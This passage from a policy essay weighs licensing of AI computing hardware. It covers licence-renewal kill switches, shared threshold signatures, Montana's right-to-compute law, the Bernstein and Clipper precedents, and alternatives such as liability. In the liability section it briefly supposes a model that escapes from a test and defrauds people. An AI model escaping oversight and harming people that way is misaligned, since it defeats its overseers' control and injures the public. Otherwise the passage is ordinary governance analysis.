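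Licences can also favour big companies because some costs are the same for a small cluster as for a large one. Suppose lawyers, audits and security staff cost $1 million for any licensed cluster. That would add 3% to the price of 1,000 H100s, at about $31,000 each, but 0.03% to the price of 100,000. A long review would also do more harm to a start-up with a year's funding than to Google.

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and their share has been growing even without a domestic licensing requirement. A high licensing threshold would apply mainly to companies of that size, but also to anyone trying to catch up with them. The licensing authority could reduce the largest companies' advantage by charging fees in proportion to cluster size, publishing its decisions and meeting fixed deadlines.

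### Keeping chips from rivals and licensing them at home

Ball thinks the export controls on China have worked reasonably well, despite notable flaws. But he argues that compute controls are better suited to denying AI to rivals than to governing it at home, where it would be "senseless" to limit computing power. He also points out that the controls grew from a narrow set of products for China to rules for every country within about two years.

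Ball sees one attraction in using chips for domestic regulation. Developers of open models can't monitor their users, and they wouldn't have to if chips could recognise malicious uses of a model. But the chip would need to examine its owner's computations. Ball calls this at best a government-mandated security vulnerability and at worst a way for the government to watch everything people compute. He cites the Chinese hackers who broke into American telephone networks partly through wiretapping systems required by US law. He also expects some users to move to an underground market.

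These objections apply to some kinds of licence much more than to others. Registries and location checks don't need to read what a chip is computing. A licence can also set conditions without reducing the amount of computing. Ball himself supports faster federal permits for large data centres that meet strict cybersecurity standards. His claim that limiting computing at home would be senseless won't persuade people who want to ban superintelligence, since they think some AI development should stop everywhere.

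### Who holds the switch

If chips need regular licence renewals to keep working, the government that signs the renewals can shut them down by not renewing the licences. It could threaten to do this during a trade dispute or a war. Banks and hospitals that used the chips would be at risk along with AI companies. An ordinary export licence gives the United States leverage over a country's next delivery of chips, but a renewal requirement would extend that leverage to chips the country had already paid for.

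Most countries would be subject to licensing decisions made elsewhere. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. He also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance. He argues that countries cut off from advanced AI would turn to informal channels or to suppliers outside Western rules, and that governments would then see less of what was happening.

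Politicians in several European countries raised a similar worry in March 2025, after the United States paused military aid to Ukraine. They asked whether the United States could disable the F-35 fighter jets their countries had bought from it. The Pentagon's F-35 office said the jets had no "kill switch", but they do depend on American software updates and spare parts. An AI chip with an expiring licence would have such a switch, so China's complaint about backdoors would be harder to dismiss.

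One proposed answer is to share the switch. Sastry and colleagues suggested that starting a risky training run could require approval from several parties, and compared this to the code locks on nuclear weapons. A "threshold signature" could do it mathematically. Each government would hold one share of a signing key, and a chip would accept a licence only if enough governments had used their shares to sign it. If there are *n* governments and a licence needs *m* of them, the number that can block it is:

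*n* − *m* + 1

With five governments, the choice of *m* has these effects.

| Signatures needed | Who can renew a licence | Who can shut a chip down by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Any one government | Only all five together |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Any three |
| 5 of 5 | Only all five together | Any one government |

If a license needs a signature from only one of the five governments, each can license its own chips and the scheme restrains nobody. If all five must sign, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. Requiring three signatures avoids both problems, but three allies could then renew the licenses for their own chips and shut down the other two countries' chips.

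The governments could prevent such selective shutdowns by agreeing to renew either every chip or none. But they would then have to renew smuggled chips and those of companies that had broken the rules, which would defeat much of the purpose of a licence.

The mathematics also doesn't determine who controls the firmware. If Nvidia could issue an update that replaced the list of approved governments, the United States might be able to order it to do so, which would make the other governments' shares worthless. Fixing the list permanently in the silicon would prevent that but make it difficult to add a member or replace a government that had collapsed. Every member would need to inspect the chip's design and samples from the factory for hidden ways around the lock.

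Gomes proposes an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency can inspect a nuclear site and report a violation, but it can't switch off a reactor. A body that could switch off the world's AI chips would have a power that governments have never given to nuclear inspectors.

### Montana's right to compute

Some American states have considered laws that would make licensing harder to introduce. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers any government action, specifically including permits, that restricts people's ability to own or use "computational resources" privately for lawful purposes. These resources include hardware, software, algorithms and networks, so the Act covers everything from a calculator to a data centre.

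A restriction that infringes the rights to property and free expression must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The interest must be "of the highest order" in protecting the public, and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. In its testimony on a similar bill, *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), the trade group NetChoice calls this strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts use.

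The Montana act's examples of compelling interests include preventing fraud, protecting people from deepfakes and dealing with nuisances caused by data centres. It doesn't mention catastrophic risks from AI, but the list is open-ended, so the state could argue that preventing a catastrophe also qualifies. A licensing requirement that started at 100,000 H100s would be easier to defend as narrow than one that started at 16. A court might also have to decide whether training without a licence is a "lawful purpose" once another law forbids it.

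The act also requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure controlled by AI. An earlier version of its title referred to "shutdown capabilities" instead, but legislators removed those words.

Montana's law binds only the state and its local governments. It doesn't override federal law, so it can't block an export licence, or a federal licence to own chips if Congress ever creates one. It could matter more for state rules on data centres. According to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed in December 2025 listed "AI compute and data center infrastructure" among the subjects where the federal government should leave state laws alone.

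Montana is the only state known to have enacted a right-to-compute law by early December 2026. New Hampshire came close with HB 1124, but its legislature sent the bill to further study after votes in March and May, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026). LegiList's *CACR 6* (2026) records that the New Hampshire House had already rejected a constitutional amendment in January. An amendment would have been stronger, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary law.

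Bills in two other states, the Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* and the South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 4657* (2025), were still in House committees in March. Both will lapse if they don't pass before the states' two-year legislative terms end in 2026.

More bills are likely because the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model laws for state legislators, has adopted the idea. The R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* says ALEC's model is essentially identical to Montana's law.

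Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, give the example of a family told that its home server is too powerful to run without special approval. They warn that states are considering compute licences that could make it illegal for universities and start-ups to train advanced models without permission, but they don't name a bill that would. Their main example, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers of very expensive models but not required a licence. Barkley and Chinault accept that the bill's thresholds were aimed at the largest developers, but fear that it would have made lower thresholds easier to pass.

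Critics, however, warn that right-to-compute laws could mainly benefit large corporations by limiting what states and towns can do about AI projects, according to Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity*. A law that protects a student's laptop and a billion-dollar data centre in the same words could increase the concentration of power that Howard feared.

### Published code and physical chips

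The free-speech argument against licensing goes back to a dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s and wanted to publish its source code. Export rules classed encryption as a munition, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favour by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*.

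The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence was therefore a "prior restraint", a rule that people must get official permission before speaking. American courts rarely allow prior restraints, and this one gave officials almost unlimited discretion, without firm deadlines or proper review by a court.

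Bernstein's victory is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The judges stressed that they were not treating all software as expression. Later in 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the Constitution protects source code, but that courts may consider what the code does when they judge a restriction.

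Neither case gives much protection to owning chips. An H100 doesn't convey its designer's ideas to a reader, and requiring a licence to own one doesn't stop anyone from publishing an algorithm. An owner could argue instead that chips are tools for producing speech, like a printing press. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers. But Minnesota had singled out the press, whereas a chip threshold would apply equally to a newspaper, a bank and an AI company.

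A court would probably apply the more lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about burning a draft card. Under that test, the government may restrict conduct for reasons unrelated to speech if its interest is important and the rule burdens speech no more than necessary. A licence requirement based on the number of chips would have a good chance of passing.

A licence for a training run would be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, especially if officials could refuse it because of what the model might output. That kind of refusal would be much closer to Bernstein's case. A licence to publish a model's weights would also be much closer, though courts have not settled whether billions of numbers that no person can read count as speech. The judges' complaints about procedure could matter too, because current export control law exempts licensing decisions from the ordinary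 process for challenging a federal agency in court.

### The Clipper chip

The nearest American precedent for a government-designed control inside a chip also comes from encryption. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen when they had legal authority. The National Security Agency designed it and kept its encryption method secret. It worked as follows:

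1. Each chip had its own secret key. Two government agencies each held half of it.
2. When two people made a call, their phones agreed on a new key for that conversation.
3. The chip sent the conversation's key along with the call, locked with the chip's own secret key.
4. Police who had authority for a wiretap would get both halves of the chip's key, unlock the conversation's key and decrypt the call.

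Private buyers could choose whether to use the Clipper chip. The government hoped to create a market by buying Clipper phones itself, while continuing to restrict exports of other strong encryption.

Civil liberties groups and much of the technology industry opposed the plan, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the American government could unlock. People who wanted privacy could use free encryption software such as PGP. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to block police access. The receiving chip checked the police-access data with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random data until some passed the check, usually in less than an hour, and then make an encrypted call that the police couldn't unlock. Few people outside government bought the phones. By 1996 the administration had moved on to other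 plans for access to encryption keys.

Data-centre chips differ from Clipper in ways that favour licensing. Clipper competed with software that anyone could copy for free, but software can't replace 100,000 GPUs, and a company that dislikes a lock on Nvidia's chips has few other suppliers. Clipper was also designed to give the government access to private conversations, while an off-switch or a location check can work without reading users' data.

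The government had already adopted Clipper as a federal standard when an outsider found the flaw. An AI chip with a similar mistake in its circuits could stay in use for years. Publishing the design and paying experts to attack it would reduce that risk. Splitting Clipper's key between two agencies also did nothing to reassure foreign buyers, because both agencies belonged to the same government.

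### A few large buildings

Supporters of hardware licensing answer that other ways of controlling dangerous AI would intrude much more on people's lives. Gomes reports that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free programs let people run compressed versions on ordinary computers. To license models or their users, a government would need to know what people had on their own machines. By contrast, Koopmanschap and Barten's figures suggest that at most about 1,300 data centres worldwide use enough power to run 10,000 H100s. Their owners are mostly large companies that already deal with planning officials and electricity suppliers.

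This answer is convincing only while the threshold is high. Sastry and colleagues, who favour compute governance, recommend excluding small-scale AI computing and all computing unrelated to AI. They also call for privacy protections and regular reviews of which chips the rules cover. A limit as low as the treaty's would cover far more than a few large buildings, and better algorithms would create continuing pressure to lower any threshold.

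Even a few large data centres can hold information about a great many people, because a cloud company's records show who its customers are and how much computing they use. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. An American licence that gave inspectors access to customer records would probably need to allow a similar review, unless courts treated data centres as closely regulated businesses, a category that includes gun dealers and few others.

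### Alternatives to licensing

Governments could also try to make AI safer without requiring permission to compute.

| Approach | When it takes effect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for large clusters or training runs | Before training | Dangerous models that need little computing power |
| Duties on the largest developers | During development and after incidents | Small or secret developers |
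| Liability | Mostly after someone is harmed | Damage too large for the developer to pay for |
| Ball's voluntary certification | Once a developer joins | Developers that stay out |

California and New York have chosen to impose duties on the largest developers. New York's law, signed in December 2025, sets safety and reporting requirements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to LexisNexis' *NY's New AI Safety Bill & More* (2025). This approach exempts small companies and avoids most of the problems with switches and chip inspections. But $3 million is about 0.03% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. The power to withdraw a licence would be a much stronger threat.

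Ball would also regulate companies instead of individual models, because developers now update their models almost weekly. The rules could then cover a company's internal security and the models it never releases. They would still miss a dangerous developer that nobody knew was large, which a chip registry might reveal.

Liability makes developers pay for harm and leaves them to decide how to prevent it. Ball accepts it for accidents that a company causes itself, such as when a model escapes from a test and defrauds people. He objects to making developers pay whenever a customer misuses a model, since a telephone company doesn't have to compensate victims of fraud committed by phone. He adds that only about half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Liability deters least in the worst cases,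 because a company can't lose more than it owns. Gomes notes that liability does little about misuse by people with no commercial motive.

Under Ball's own proposal, the government would authorise several private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball hopes that competition between these bodies would make capture less likely than with a single agency. They might also compete by being lenient, but he includes safeguards against that. Joining would be voluntary, so the scheme would attract developers that feared being sued, but a secret project would have no reason to apply.
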